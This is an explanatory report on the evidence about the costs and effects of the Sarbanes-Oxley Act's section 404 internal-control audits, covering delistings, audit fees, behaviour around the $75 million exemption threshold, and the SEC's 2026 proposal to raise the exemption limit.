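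Timing may explain part of the conflict. The early postponements spared companies the expensive first year of a new process, while by 2009 the audit had become cheaper and investors had seen it working at larger companies. This would not fully explain the Espahbodis' result, though, because their total includes the early postponements. The effects are also small compared with the usual price movements of thinly traded shares. Investors in small companies probably saw both a cost and a benefit in section 404, but share prices do not show which was larger.

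### Companies that left the market

Critics of the Act also predicted that it would drive companies off the stock market. A company "goes private" when a buyer, often an investment fund or the company's own managers, buys all its publicly held shares. Engel, Hayes and Wang (2007) compared the 33 months after the Act with the 33 months before it and found that going private had become markedly more common. The increase came mostly from small companies whose shares seldom traded. The median company that went private after the Act was worth $23 million, less than half as much as the median before it.

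A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the Act's effects from those of everything else that changed in 2002. Interest rates were low and investment funds were buying more companies. Leuz found a similar trend in Britain, where the Act applied only to the few companies that were also listed in the United States.

Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, in *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, used foreign companies to correct for such trends. They measured how often the buyers of public companies were private rather than public, and compared the change in the United States with the change abroad. If, for example, private buyers' share of takeovers had risen from 30 to 40 percent in the United States and from 30 to 38 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect of the Act would be two percentage points. Kamar (2009), in *SOX and Going-Private Decisions*, explained that earlier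 researchers had had trouble ruling out hidden causes that coincided with the law.

They found no increase in private buyouts for American companies overall, but buyouts became more common among companies worth less than $30 million in the first year after the Act. Coates and Srinivasan doubt that section 404 was the reason, because most of these companies were too small to have ever had to pay for the auditor's opinion on their controls. The managers could not have known that in 2003, when the SEC had only delayed the requirement. Some may have sold their companies to avoid a cost they would never have faced. In that case the Act did drive those companies off the stock market, even though its final terms would not have.

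Evidence from buyout financing also counts against the theory that larger companies went private to escape the Act. Buyers usually borrow to pay for a buyout, and if they issue high-yield bonds to the public, the company still has to file reports with the SEC and obey most of the Act. Buyers trying to escape it should therefore have switched to bank loans after 2002. Robert Bartlett (2006) found no such switch except among companies with a book value below about $220 million. In the largest buyouts, buyers relied more than before on debt that kept the company under the Act.

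The evidence is stronger for companies that "went dark". Such a company keeps its outside shareholders but cancels its SEC registration and stops publishing reports, which the rules allow if it has few enough shareholders of record. Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008) counted 370 companies that did this in 2002–2004 (about 123 a year), against 114 in 1998–2001 (about 29 a year). They also checked whether companies reacted to successive announcements about section 404 deadlines, which makes it harder to blame the increase on the economy.

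Even so, some of these companies would have left the market without the law. Unusually many small companies had first sold shares to the public in the mid-to-late 1990s, and small companies often fail, so Coates and Srinivasan would expect a wave of departures a few years later anyway. The companies that went dark were performing poorly and were closer to financial distress than those that stayed, with worse accounts and weaker boards. Some probably could not afford to comply, while at others managers had something to hide and benefited from disclosing less. When a company with something to hide leaves, the law has removed a risky share from the market, but existing shareholders know even less than before.

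### New companies and foreign ones

Far fewer American companies went public in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and the drop was steepest among small companies. Small offerings dropped in 2001, a year before the Act, which suggests that compliance costs were not the cause, even though they would explain why the drop was steepest among small companies. Gao, Ritter and Zhu (2013) found that the decline was under way well before the law, and that small companies did not return after the SEC lightened the rules and Congress exempted them from the section 404(b) audit. They think technology has made size and speed more valuable, so a small company with a good product now earns more by selling itself to a large one than by growing on its own.

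Bova and colleagues (2013) give the critics some support. They found that after the Act private American companies, especially small ones, became more likely to sell themselves to another company than to list their shares, while similar British companies did not. If technology alone explained the change, British companies should have changed too. However, a 2003 survey of 336 finance chiefs at companies considering a listing found that neither section 404 nor the SEC's disclosure rules was a significant concern. The survey came before anyone had paid for an internal-control audit, so the finance chiefs may have underestimated the cost.

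Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu, in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (2024), estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median public company 4.1 percent of its market value. They inferred this from the effort companies make to stay just under the size limits at which rules begin to apply. The estimate covers rules from several laws, not only Sarbanes-Oxley. The cost deterred new listings more than it pushed existing companies out, but it explained only a small part of the fall in the number of public companies.

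The companies that did list may have benefited. New shares normally jump on their first day of trading because the company has sold them too cheaply. Johnson and Madura (2009) found that this jump shrank in the United States after the Act but not in a matched group of Canadian offerings. They also found that newly listed American companies stopped losing money for investors over their first year. Buyers may have become surer of what they were getting. But first-day jumps had been enormous during the internet boom, so the end of the boom is at least as likely an explanation, unless it had inflated the Canadian offerings just as much.

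Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008) found that fewer foreign companies entered American stock markets after the Act, and that those that stayed away were more likely to choose London. The companies that stayed away were smaller and less profitable, and more of them came from developed countries. The foreign companies that still chose New York were larger and more profitable than before and came from less developed countries. Their extra size more than made up for the missing small companies, so the United States gained in total market value.

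Piotroski and Srinivasan explain this pattern with John Coffee's theory of "bonding". A company from a country with weak courts and lax regulators can reassure investors by submitting to strict American rules. Stricter rules make that reassurance more valuable to a large company from such a country, but they add little for a small German or Australian company because investors already trust its home regulator. The theory explains new listings better than withdrawals. Hostak and colleagues (2013) found that the foreign companies that gave up their American listings tended to have weak boards and to come from countries that protect investors poorly, so in theory they had the most to gain by staying. Their managers may have preferred less scrutiny.

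Companies that left US markets did not always escape such rules for long. In 2006 Japan adopted a law with its own versions of sections 302 and 404. The European Union issued a directive the same year that followed much of the Act, though countries such as Britain and the Netherlands did not require the separate auditor's opinion.

### Did companies become too cautious?

If executives feared prison or a lawsuit over an accounting error, they might have avoided risky projects altogether. In 2003 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said business leaders had been "quite circumspect" about major new investments. William Donaldson, then chairman of the SEC, predicted a "loss of risk-taking zeal". Such caution could easily cost more than audits, because it would affect companies of every size and slow the growth of the whole economy.

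Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter (2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones from 1994 to 2006 and found that the American companies had become more cautious. They spent less on equipment and research, held more cash and borrowed less, and their share prices became less volatile. The changes were greater at large companies. Kang, Liu and Qi (2010) likewise found that investment had fallen in the United States relative to Britain.

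Albuquerque and Zhu (2013) tested the same claim by comparing American companies just above the $75 million line, which had to comply with section 404, with those just below it. Investment fell by a similar amount in both groups after the Act. They also found that the decline had begun in 1999 or earlier. Other researchers have traced the growth in cash holdings and the fall in borrowing back to the early 1980s. Comparisons with Britain or Canada cannot separate the Act's effect from a decline that was already under way only in the United States, and Coates and Srinivasan conclude that the foreign comparisons probably measured that earlier decline.

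The early start of the decline is stronger evidence against blaming the Act than the comparison at $75 million. Section 404 is only one part of the Act, and chief executives on both sides of the line had to certify their accounts and faced the same tougher penalties. If fear of personal liability made them cautious, investment would have fallen equally in both groups, which is what Albuquerque and Zhu found. Their test also covered only small companies, whereas Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter found the greatest changes at large ones. The Act may therefore have reduced risk-taking at large companies somewhat, but nobody has separated that effect from the earlier trend.

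Lower investment is not always a loss, because managers who can hide poor results find it easier to keep spending on bad projects. Cheng, Dhaliwal and Zhang (2013) found that companies invested more efficiently after fixing weaknesses in their internal controls. To count a fall in spending as a cost of the Act, researchers would need to know which projects companies dropped and whether those projects would have paid off.

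## What companies paid for the internal-control audit

Nobody has clearly shown whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made companies more cautious, but its direct costs are easier to trace because companies paid bills for them. Most came from section 404, which covers internal controls. In the first year, companies paid far more than they or the government had expected. Costs then fell for several years, but the burden of section 404 is still greatest for smaller companies.

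### The $91,000 forecast

The SEC estimated the cost of the managers' section 404(a) report in its final rule of June 2003 (Federal Register, 2003). It assumed that a company would spend an average of 383 hours on each annual assessment and five hours on each quarterly update. At most companies, staff would do three-quarters of the work at $200 an hour, and outside professionals would do the rest at $300. The estimated total for roughly 13,600 companies was $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 each. An SEC (2003) paper on the rule divided the $91,000 into about $55,600 of staff time and $35,300 of outside help.

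The figure was an average over three years. The SEC assumed that the work would drop by 75 percent after the first year and stay at that level, which makes the average half the first-year cost. Its forecast for the first year was therefore about $180,000. It made no estimate for the section 404(b) audit, because the PCAOB had not yet written the auditing standard. The SEC noted that many commenters on the rule thought the auditor's fee might be substantial.

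In 2007, Harvard law professor Hal Scott told the House Small Business Committee that the SEC's estimate of what section 404 would cost companies had been "off by a factor of 48" (*Sarbanes-Oxley 404*). Representative Patrick McHenry had made the same claim a year earlier. The multiple matches a survey by Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of finance chiefs. According to Euromoney, the 217 companies surveyed spent an average of $4.36 million on section 404 in its first year, about 48 times the SEC's estimate of $91,000.

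Coates and Srinivasan point out that the critics had misread the SEC's forecast. The SEC had estimated only the cost of the managers' own report, while the $4.36 million survey figure included auditors' fees. The surveyed companies had average revenues of $5 billion, whereas the SEC averaged over all public companies, including thousands of tiny ones, and had warned that large corporations would pay substantially more. The survey also covered only the first year, while the SEC's estimate was a three-year average.

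The $91,000 figure was easy to mistake for the full cost of complying. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, made that mistake when it summarized the rule in 2003. CFO magazine later wrote that the number had attained "an iconic status in the world of finance".

Even so, the SEC seems to have underestimated the cost of the internal work that its forecast did cover by a factor of between three and eight. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) gives the average costs reported in a survey that the SEC ran in 2008 and 2009: $434,000 for staff, $208,000 for consultants and $83,000 for other expenses, excluding the auditor's fee. The total of $725,000 is about eight times the forecast. Larger companies were probably over-represented among the respondents, however. If all the respondents were above the size limit for the section 404(b) audit, and the roughly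 60 percent of public companies below it spent nothing, the average across all companies would be about $290,000, still three times the forecast.

### The first-year bill

Companies did not forecast their own costs well either. William Sinnett of FEI's research foundation tracked surveys in which the association's members expected to spend $1.93 million on average in January 2004 and $3.14 million by July. The actual average was $4.36 million, more than twice the January estimate.

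The best-known estimate for very large companies is higher. It comes from *Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Costs and Remediation of Deficiencies* (Charles River Associates, 2005), which the four largest accounting firms commissioned. The study covered 90 of their Fortune 1000 clients, with average revenue of $8.1 billion. In 2004 these companies spent an average of $5.9 million on staff, consultants, software and other expenses, plus $1.9 million on the audit of their controls, for a total of $7.8 million, or about 0.1 percent of revenue. Coates and Srinivasan present the $5.9 million as the whole cost. Adding the auditors' fees raises the long-run cost for the Fortune 1000, estimated earlier at roughly $120 billion, to about $156 billion, still a small fraction of the loss in Ivy Zhang's first draft.

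Both sets of figures came from groups that had a reason to skew them. The accounting firms were selling the new audits, and the $5.9 million was their own estimate of what their clients had spent. FEI's members were paying for the audits and wanted lighter rules. Both groups still found that the typical large company had spent millions.

### How auditors worked under the 2004 standard

Timing made the first year harder. According to GAO, whose 2006 report examined the effect on smaller companies, the PCAOB published a draft auditing standard in October 2003 and the final version the following March. The SEC approved it on 17 June 2004, and larger companies had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November. The work then went roughly as follows:

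1. Managers wrote down the company's controls, tested them and published an assessment. Many companies were documenting their controls for the first time.
2. The auditor reviewed that assessment and tested the controls again. Much of this was by "walk-through", in which an auditor follows a transaction, such as a single sale, from the customer's order through the company's records to the accounts, checking the controls along the way.
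3. The auditor graded the flaws. A "control deficiency" was any flaw that could keep employees from catching errors in time. It became a "significant deficiency" if there was more than a remote chance that a more than trivial error would get through, and a material weakness if the error could be material.
4. The auditor gave one opinion on the managers' assessment and another on the controls themselves, in addition to the usual opinion on the accounts.

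"More than remote" sounds like a low bar, and auditors who feared missing something had good reason to treat it as one. In November 2005, after the first round of audits, a PCAOB member was still explaining that the phrase meant "reasonably possible". In the same speech, published by the PCAOB as *Panel on Sarbanes-Oxley Act Compliance*, the member also reminded auditors to look for material weaknesses rather than lesser deficiencies.

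According to the Charles River figures, the average company fixed 271 flaws before the end of the year and had about 77 left. Almost 96 percent of the remaining flaws were in the lowest grade, and the 90 companies had only five material weaknesses left between them. Nobody had to grade the flaws that companies fixed in time, so some of the 271 may have been serious. But much of the money evidently went on finding and recording minor flaws.

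Auditors also did some of the work twice. The PCAOB had intended them to audit the controls and the accounts together, since evidence about one is useful for the other, but GAO found that the standard arrived too late for them to do this in the first year.

### What the 2007 standard changed

The PCAOB replaced the standard in 2007. Auditors now start from the accounts as a whole and test the controls that would prevent the most likely material errors. At a small software company, for example, an auditor might concentrate on when the company records its sales and spend little time on petty cash. Auditors can do less at smaller or simpler companies, rely more on tests by the company's own staff, and replace elaborate walk-throughs with other methods. They audit the controls and the accounts together. The definition of a material weakness now refers to a "reasonable possibility" of a material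 error, which is how the PCAOB member had read it in 2005.

Coates and Srinivasan report that most respondents to the SEC's 2008–2009 survey thought the 2007 changes had cut their costs by at least 25 percent a year. They also cite Doogar, Sivadasan and Solomon (2010), who found that audit fees were lower under the new standard and more closely matched to each client's risk of fraud.

But costs had been falling before 2007. In FEI's surveys, the average fell from $4.36 million for 2004 to $3.8 million for 2005, $2.9 million for 2006 and $1.7 million for 2007. Different companies answered each year, and CFO reported FEI's warning that the years were not directly comparable. The average fell 13 percent in 2005, far less than the 46 percent that the accounting firms had forecast for their large clients. *Big four releases SOX 404 report* summarizes a later study, paid for by the firms, in which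 2005 costs fell 44 percent for larger companies, to $4.8 million, and 31 percent for smaller ones, to $860,000.

The 2006 survey helps separate the effect of companies' growing experience from that of the new standard. According to CFO, companies used an average of 18,070 hours of staff time that year, equal to about nine full-time employees and 10 percent less than in 2005. Hours from outside consultants fell by 14 percent, but the auditors' fee for the section 404(b) audit fell by only 0.8 percent, to $1.2 million. Companies were learning to do their own part more cheaply, but the small drop in fees suggests that the auditors' part would not have become much cheaper without a new standard.

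Financial Executives International's *FEI Survey* (2008) found that members' total audit fees rose slightly in 2007, to $3.6 million. Coates and Srinivasan report that by 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the section 404(b) audit, about 30 percent of their audit fees.

### The burden on small companies

Some of the work costs almost the same for a company of any size. A company needs someone who understands the accounting rules whether it has 50 employees or 50,000, and it needs several people in accounts before one can approve payments and another send them. About 60 percent of the small companies that answered GAO's 2006 survey found it difficult to divide duties this way. One executive told GAO that the rules on stock options were too complex for the company's staff, so it was easier to let the auditor correct the mistakes and report a material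 weakness.

GAO compared audit fees with revenue before and after the first section 404(b) audits. The table gives GAO's median fees in dollars per $100 of revenue, as reproduced in *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* (Gates and Leuschner, 2007), written for the research institute RAND.

| Market value of company | 2003, all companies | 2004, no section 404(b) audit | 2004, with section 404(b) audit |
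|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75 million | $0.64 | $0.79 | $1.14 |
| $75–250 million | $0.29 | $0.35 | $0.56 |
| $250–500 million | $0.18 | $0.26 | $0.40 |
| $500–700 million | $0.15 | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| $700 million–$1 billion | $0.13 | $0.12 | $0.25 |
| Over $1 billion | $0.07 | $0.07 | $0.13 |

At these rates, a company with $20 million of revenue would pay its auditor $228,000, and one with $5 billion would pay $6.5 million. Most of the gap between $1.14 and $0.13 per $100 of revenue existed before the Act, although people often quote it as the Act's effect. In 2003 the smallest companies already paid about nine times as much per dollar of revenue as the largest, and the ratio was about the same in 2004. The gap did widen in dollars, since the section 404(b) audit was associated with an extra 35 cents per $100 of revenue at the smallest companies and six cents at the largest.

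The $1.14 figure is also unreliable. Only 66 of the 2,263 companies in the smallest group had the audit in 2004, and they were not typical of small companies. Some had volunteered for it, and others may have been above the size limit at midyear and lost value afterward.

Audit fees were only part of the expense. Of the 158 smaller companies that answered GAO's survey, 128 had hired another accounting firm or a consultant to help with section 404, for fees ranging from $3,000 to more than $1.4 million. At some companies, the chief financial officer and accounting staff spent up to 90 percent of their time on complying with the Act before the first report. Nearly half said they had postponed or canceled improvements to their operations. These problems arose mostly in the first year, but small companies had little revenue over which to spread the expense.

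### Newly covered companies since 2020

Companies still become subject to section 404(b) when they outgrow an exemption. GAO's 2025 report examined 98 companies that did so between 2020 and 2022. Their median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they became subject to the audit. It had risen by $80,000 the year before, when some companies were already paying their auditors to check that they were ready. It rose by $47,000 the year after.

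Audit fees tend to rise as companies grow, so GAO also ran a regression on 96 growing companies, controlling for revenue and changes from year to year. Fees were an estimated 19 percent higher after a company lost its exemption. GAO warned that the sample was too small to represent public companies in general. Fast-growing companies are also more likely to outgrow an exemption, and fast growth can make an audit harder in ways that revenue does not capture.

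The increase was much smaller than in the early years. GAO cites a study by Kinney and Shepardson, who found that fees rose by more than 50 percent at companies that became subject to the audit from 2004 through 2007. An auditing standard that was cheaper to apply and experienced auditors probably account for much of the difference. For some companies, though, the increase is still large. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 of internal costs.

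Sources disagree about whether costs are rising again. The consulting firm Protiviti, which surveys companies every year, found that internal costs were roughly flat from 2016 to 2023. But finance executives and directors told GAO that the PCAOB's inspectors were demanding more documentation. One director said that at a single company, the hours auditors spent testing controls had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and fees from about $900,000 to $3 million. The PCAOB replied that neither its standard nor its inspection approach had changed. Both accounts could be true if auditors responded to inspectors' criticism by doing more than the standard required.

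### Where executives saw benefits

After the first year of section 404, 94 percent of executives in FEI's 2005 survey said that its costs exceeded its benefits, according to Accounting Today, although 55 percent also thought it gave investors more confidence in their companies' accounts.

Opinion had softened by December 2008 and January 2009, when 2,901 companies answered an SEC survey. Alexander and colleagues (2013) analyzed the answers and found that executives credited section 404 with better controls, better financial reporting and a greater ability to prevent and detect fraud. Still, only 19 percent thought the benefits had exceeded the costs in the financial years completed after the 2007 changes, and another 20 percent thought the two were equal. The share seeing a net benefit was 26 percent among those answering for a year still in progress. Executives whose companies had been through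 more section 404(b) audits were also more favorable.

GAO surveyed 746 companies for a 2013 report, and a quarter replied. Of those that replied, 80 percent said that the section 404(b) audit had improved their controls, 53 percent that it had improved their financial reporting and 46 percent that it helped them prevent and detect fraud. Only 30 percent thought it had raised investors' confidence in their own company, and 16 percent that it made raising money easier. But 52 percent said they had more confidence in the accounts of other companies that had the audit.

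The SEC's respondents gave similar answers. Forty percent said the Act had made them more confident in other companies' accounts, while 27 percent thought it had increased investor confidence. This would make sense if much of the benefit of an audit goes to outsiders. Executives see the full cost of their own company's audit but benefit from other companies' audits without paying for them. Surveys of executives therefore probably understate the benefits to investors, who did not pay the auditor directly and were not surveyed. But the surveys also cannot show that the accounts improved.

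### What the figures leave out

Auditors' fees are public, but the cost of the work a company's own staff do for section 404 is not. A company's accountants answer auditors' questions between other tasks, and software bought for section 404 may also run the payroll, so executives who fill in a survey have to guess how much to count. The internal-control audit has no separate price either, because auditors now combine it with the audit of the financial statements and charge one fee, so GAO used total fees in 2025.

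First-year figures also include the cost of one-time work, such as writing down procedures. Some of this work was overdue, because the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 had already required public companies to keep adequate accounting controls and many had neglected them. Coates and Srinivasan argue that the cost of catching up should not be attributed to Sarbanes-Oxley. That is fair as a matter of law, but many companies would probably not have spent the money without section 404. An estimate that excludes this cost should also exclude the benefit of the better controls that resulted.

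Audit fees were also rising before the Act, and the scandals would probably have pushed them higher without it. GAO reported in 2006 that the smallest companies without a section 404(b) audit paid a median fee of $0.79 per $100 of revenue in 2004, compared with $0.64 for all companies of that size a year earlier. Something other than the new audit was raising fees, perhaps auditors' fear of lawsuits or of the PCAOB's inspectors. A simple comparison of fees before and after 2004 therefore attributes too much of the increase to section 404. Peter Iliev tried to isolate its share by comparing companies on either side of the $75 million limit.

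## Companies just above and just below the exemption line

In its first years, section 404 applied only to companies with a public float of at least $75 million. Researchers could therefore compare companies just above that line with similar, exempt companies just below it. Most studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lacked such a comparison group, and this one has produced the best evidence of what section 404 caused. The findings matter again because in May 2026 the SEC proposed raising its limits enough that about 1,600 more companies could drop the section 404(b) audit.

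### How a threshold comparison works

Two companies with floats of $74 million and $76 million are about the same size, and a small rise in the first company's share price could have put it over the line. If the second company pays its auditor much more, the law is the most likely reason. With data on many companies, a researcher can plot audit fees against float on each side of the line. Fees rise gradually with company size, so size cannot explain a sudden jump at exactly $75 million. If fees climb toward $400,000 as companies approach the line, and companies just over it pay $650,000, the estimated effect of the law is $250,000.

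The SEC set the $75 million line in September 2002 to decide which companies had to file their reports faster, and only later used it for section 404. It did not base the figure on whether companies of that size had unusually good or bad controls. Companies on both sides of the line went through the same market collapse and had to obey most of the same new rules, so neither the collapse nor those shared rules can explain a gap between the two groups.

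The method has limits. Few companies are within a million dollars or so of the line, so researchers have to include companies further from it. Jennifer McCallen and her co-authors, in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School site, used companies with floats from $25 million to $125 million. The wider the band, the more its two halves differ in ways unrelated to the law. Companies above the line also had less time to file their reports, which may have affected their accounts. And if section 404 made investors trust the whole market more, companies on both sides gained, and comparing them would not show that gain.

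The years a study covers also matter. Until December 2007, companies below the line were exempt from all of section 404, so a comparison from those years measures the combined effect of the managers' report and the auditor's opinion. After that, the smaller companies also had to publish the managers' report, and only the auditor's opinion separated the two groups.

### How the exemption grew

| Date | Who acted | What changed |
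|---|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | SEC | Repeatedly postponed section 404 for companies with a float below $75 million |
| 2010 | Congress | Exempted those companies from the section 404(b) audit permanently |
| 2012 | Congress | Exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC | Exempted companies with revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million |
| May 2026 | SEC | Proposed exempting companies with a float below $2 billion, and every company in its first five years of public reporting |

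The SEC first planned for every company to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 September 2003. For small companies, it moved that date to April 2005, then July 2005, July 2006, July 2007 and finally December 2007. Even then, only the managers' report was due. The auditor's opinion was supposed to follow a year later, but the SEC postponed it again in 2008 and 2009, and Congress then abolished the requirement for these companies.

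Congress also told the SEC in 2010 to study how to lighten the burden on companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million. In April 2011 the SEC's staff reported that costs had fallen since the 2007 auditing standard and that auditors' tests generally found flaws that managers had not disclosed. They recommended keeping the requirement unchanged. A year later Congress exempted newly listed companies anyway, if they had revenue below $1 billion and a float under $700 million. The revenue limit has since risen with inflation to $1.235 billion.

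The SEC itself decided to create the 2020 exemption, reasoning that companies with little revenue have less of it to misstate and could spend the money saved on auditors on research or hiring. These companies must still maintain internal controls and have managers assess them (*Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions*, Federal Register, 2020). The SEC acknowledged, however, that among low-revenue companies, those required to have the audit had made fewer serious corrections to their accounts than those that were not.

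By 2024 fewer than half of public companies still needed the audit, about 2,750 of the 5,971 analyzed in the SEC's latest proposal, *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026).

### What happened at $75 million

Peter Iliev published the best-known comparison in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. He found that section 404 roughly doubled the audit fees of small companies in their first year of compliance. Those companies reported more conservative earnings, with lower accruals, than similar companies that did not have to comply, and their shares did worse. Iliev concluded that the costs of section 404 had outweighed its benefits for small companies.

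The fee result is the firmest of these, because companies publish what they pay their auditors and the increase was so large. The fall in accruals is harder to interpret. Companies may have booked less income ahead of the cash because the law curbed exaggeration, or because auditors, doing a new kind of audit under a new regulator, insisted on caution. Caution can lead companies to understate profit, which is no more accurate than overstating it.

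The fall in share value is good evidence that investors thought section 404, as it then stood, cost these companies more than it was worth. They were judging the whole section in its most expensive year, under an auditing standard that the PCAOB replaced in 2007, and for very small companies. The gains Ivy Zhang found from the postponements were at companies below the line. Among companies above it, whose median market value was $509 million, those with longer extensions did not gain significantly more than the others.

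Iliev also noticed that some companies seemed to have held down their 2004 float to avoid section 404. This is a problem for the method, which assumes that companies fall on either side of the line more or less by chance. If managers can choose their side, the companies just below the line will include unusually many that wanted to avoid the audit, perhaps because their controls were poor. A researcher can avoid this problem by sorting companies by their float from before the SEC tied section 404 to the limit.

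### Companies that kept themselves small

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) examines how companies stayed under the line. The researchers compared companies below $75 million with companies worth up to $150 million that had already crossed it. Until December 2005, a company that had crossed could become exempt only if its float and its revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years, so the comparison companies had little to gain from shrinking slightly. The researchers then checked whether the difference between the two groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the Act.

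It had. After the SEC's first postponement, a company below the line was 8.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison companies to be below it a year later, according to an April 2008 draft by Gao and colleagues. (Across the whole sample, 77 percent of companies were.) The draft describes several ways in which they managed it:

- Companies with a float of at least $45 million, which were in most danger of crossing, cut investment by 3.3 percent of total assets compared with smaller exempt companies.
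- Companies below the line became more likely to pay dividends or buy back shares, by 1.9 percentage points at the smaller ones and a further 3.2 points at the larger ones. In the sample as a whole, 9.8 percent made such payments in a year.
- At the larger exempt companies, the number of shares in outsiders' hands fell by about 4 percent relative to the smaller ones.
- They published more bad news in their second financial quarter. The SEC measured a company's float on the last business day of that quarter, so a low share price on that one day was enough.
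- They were 5.4 percentage points less likely to report higher earnings in that quarter than a year earlier, and their earnings then rebounded unusually strongly in the next one.

The rebound is the most telling detail because a company whose business had really weakened would not usually recover on schedule. The finding on bad news is less certain because the researchers classified press releases by hand and had only 175 company-quarters. They found no drop in sales of new shares after adjusting for other differences between the companies.

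Gao, Wu and Zimmerman did not try to establish why managers did this. Some managers may have thought the audit a waste of money, and avoiding it would have served shareholders if the investment the company gave up was worth less than the audit would have cost. Others may have been protecting perks that good controls would have exposed. Either way, an exemption meant to help small companies gave some of them a reason not to grow.

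Companies seem to have mostly stopped clustering just below the exemption line. The SEC cites research in which companies crowded just under $75 million in 2003–2009 but hardly at all in 2010–2015. Cheaper audits are a plausible reason, since the exemption had become permanent by then, which should have made staying small more attractive. But a study by Ewens, Xiao and Xu that estimated the cost of disclosure rules found companies clustering under three different size limits between 1992 and 2018, mostly by borrowing money instead of selling shares. A company that borrows to stay under a limit may look like any other.

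### Weaknesses that nobody reports

An exempt company saves the fee for an audit of its internal controls, but its investors have only the managers' word that the controls work. In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that this audit added an average of $73,165 a year to the audit fees of companies worth less than $300 million. They judged that the savings from exemption were smaller than the losses that followed when managers of exempt companies failed to disclose weaknesses in the controls and left them unrepaired.

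The saving in that calculation is much easier to estimate than the loss. Nobody can count undisclosed weaknesses directly, so researchers must infer which companies probably had them, and those companies may do badly for other reasons. The direction of the finding is still plausible because it fits what the SEC's staff saw in 2011, when auditors were uncovering flaws that managers had missed or kept quiet about.

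The SEC's figures show how often managers reported that their company's controls were ineffective, averaged over the financial years 2021 to 2024. At first, these figures seem to be simpler evidence for the same point.

| Group | Section 404(b) audit | Managers reporting ineffective controls |
|---|---|---|
| Float of $700 million or more | Required | 5.2% |
| Float of $75 million to $700 million, and revenue of at least $100 million | Required, except at newly listed companies | 15.7% |
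| Smaller or low-revenue companies | Not required | 41.8% |

These rates do not show that audits work. Nearly all companies in the top and middle groups have the audit, yet the middle group reported ineffective controls three times as often as the top group. Size must therefore matter a great deal apart from the audit, and the exempt companies are the smallest. They are also more often young and losing money, and such companies tend to have weak controls no matter who inspects them.

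A good audit should push the reported rate in opposite directions, because it makes weaknesses rarer but also makes those that exist more likely to be found. Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, found that small companies disclosed substantially more weaknesses when they first went through the audit. However, a company that repairs a weakness before the end of the year does not have to report it in the annual assessment, so the 5 percent and 16 percent rates may be low partly because auditors prompted early repairs. The same rates could therefore result from audits that work well or from audits that do nothing.

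Reporting a weakness often does not get it fixed. About a quarter of exempt companies reported ineffective controls four years in a row, compared with 4 percent of the middle group. Many exempt companies evidently cannot afford the repair or see no need for it. Yet they corrected their accounts only slightly more often, with 5.4 percent later making a serious correction to their accounts for 2021–2023, compared with 4.8 percent of the middle group. Both figures leave out newly listed companies. However, many exempt companies have hardly any revenue to misreport, which lowers their correction rate.

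The 2020 exemption allowed a cleaner test because it lifted the audit requirement from companies that had been having the audit. In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (2024), Jennifer McCallen and colleagues compared these companies with others that were still required to have it. Most of the newly exempt companies stopped paying for the audit, but McCallen and colleagues found no significant difference in the weaknesses that managers disclosed or in the quality of the accounts. Disclosures should have dropped if auditors had been forcing managers to admit to weaknesses.

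This is stronger evidence than a comparison of large companies with small ones, and it favors the exemption. It may still understate what audits do in the long run. The newly exempt companies had recently been audited, and procedures that an auditor has just tested do not break down in a year or two. Ge, Koester and McVay studied an earlier exemption, and many of the companies it covered had never had their controls audited. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from a company's first few audits. That would be a reason to require audits at every company for a few years and then let them stop, roughly the reverse of the relief Congress gave newly listed companies in 2012.

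### The proposal to raise the limit to $2 billion

The SEC's plan, published on 19 May 2026, would replace the present overlapping categories with two. Companies with a float of at least $2 billion (up from $700 million for the top category today) would have the full set of duties, including the section 404(b) audit, once they had been reporting to the SEC for five years. All others would be exempt from the audit. As of autumn 2026, the SEC had not made a final decision on the plan.

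The SEC estimates that 1,596 companies would become exempt from the audit, close to 60 percent of those that must now have it. The newly exempt companies comprise 964 in today's top category and 632 in the second, where floats can be as low as $75 million.

GAO found a median fee increase of $219,000 at companies losing their exemption. If each of the 1,596 companies in the plan saved that much, the total would be roughly $350 million a year. The savings could be larger, because this estimate leaves out the time of the companies' own staff, and because the companies in the plan are larger than the ones GAO studied and larger companies pay more. They could also be smaller. Growth explains some of the increase GAO found, and fees may not fall as much when a company leaves the audit as they rose when it entered. The 1,596 also include banks that must have their controls audited under separate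 banking rules.

The accounting firms seem to expect a loss of about that size. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. The SEC's headline saving of about $1.9 billion a year is much larger because it covers every change in the plan, including shorter annual reports and less disclosure about executives' pay.

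The SEC argues that exempt companies could spend the savings on their businesses, and that more companies might join or stay on the stock market, though the evidence on listings is weak. It also argues that companies of this size usually have analysts, journalists and large investment funds watching them, which may keep their accounts honest without an audit of their controls. The exempt companies would make up only about 6 percent of the market's total float, and those that value the audit could keep paying for it.

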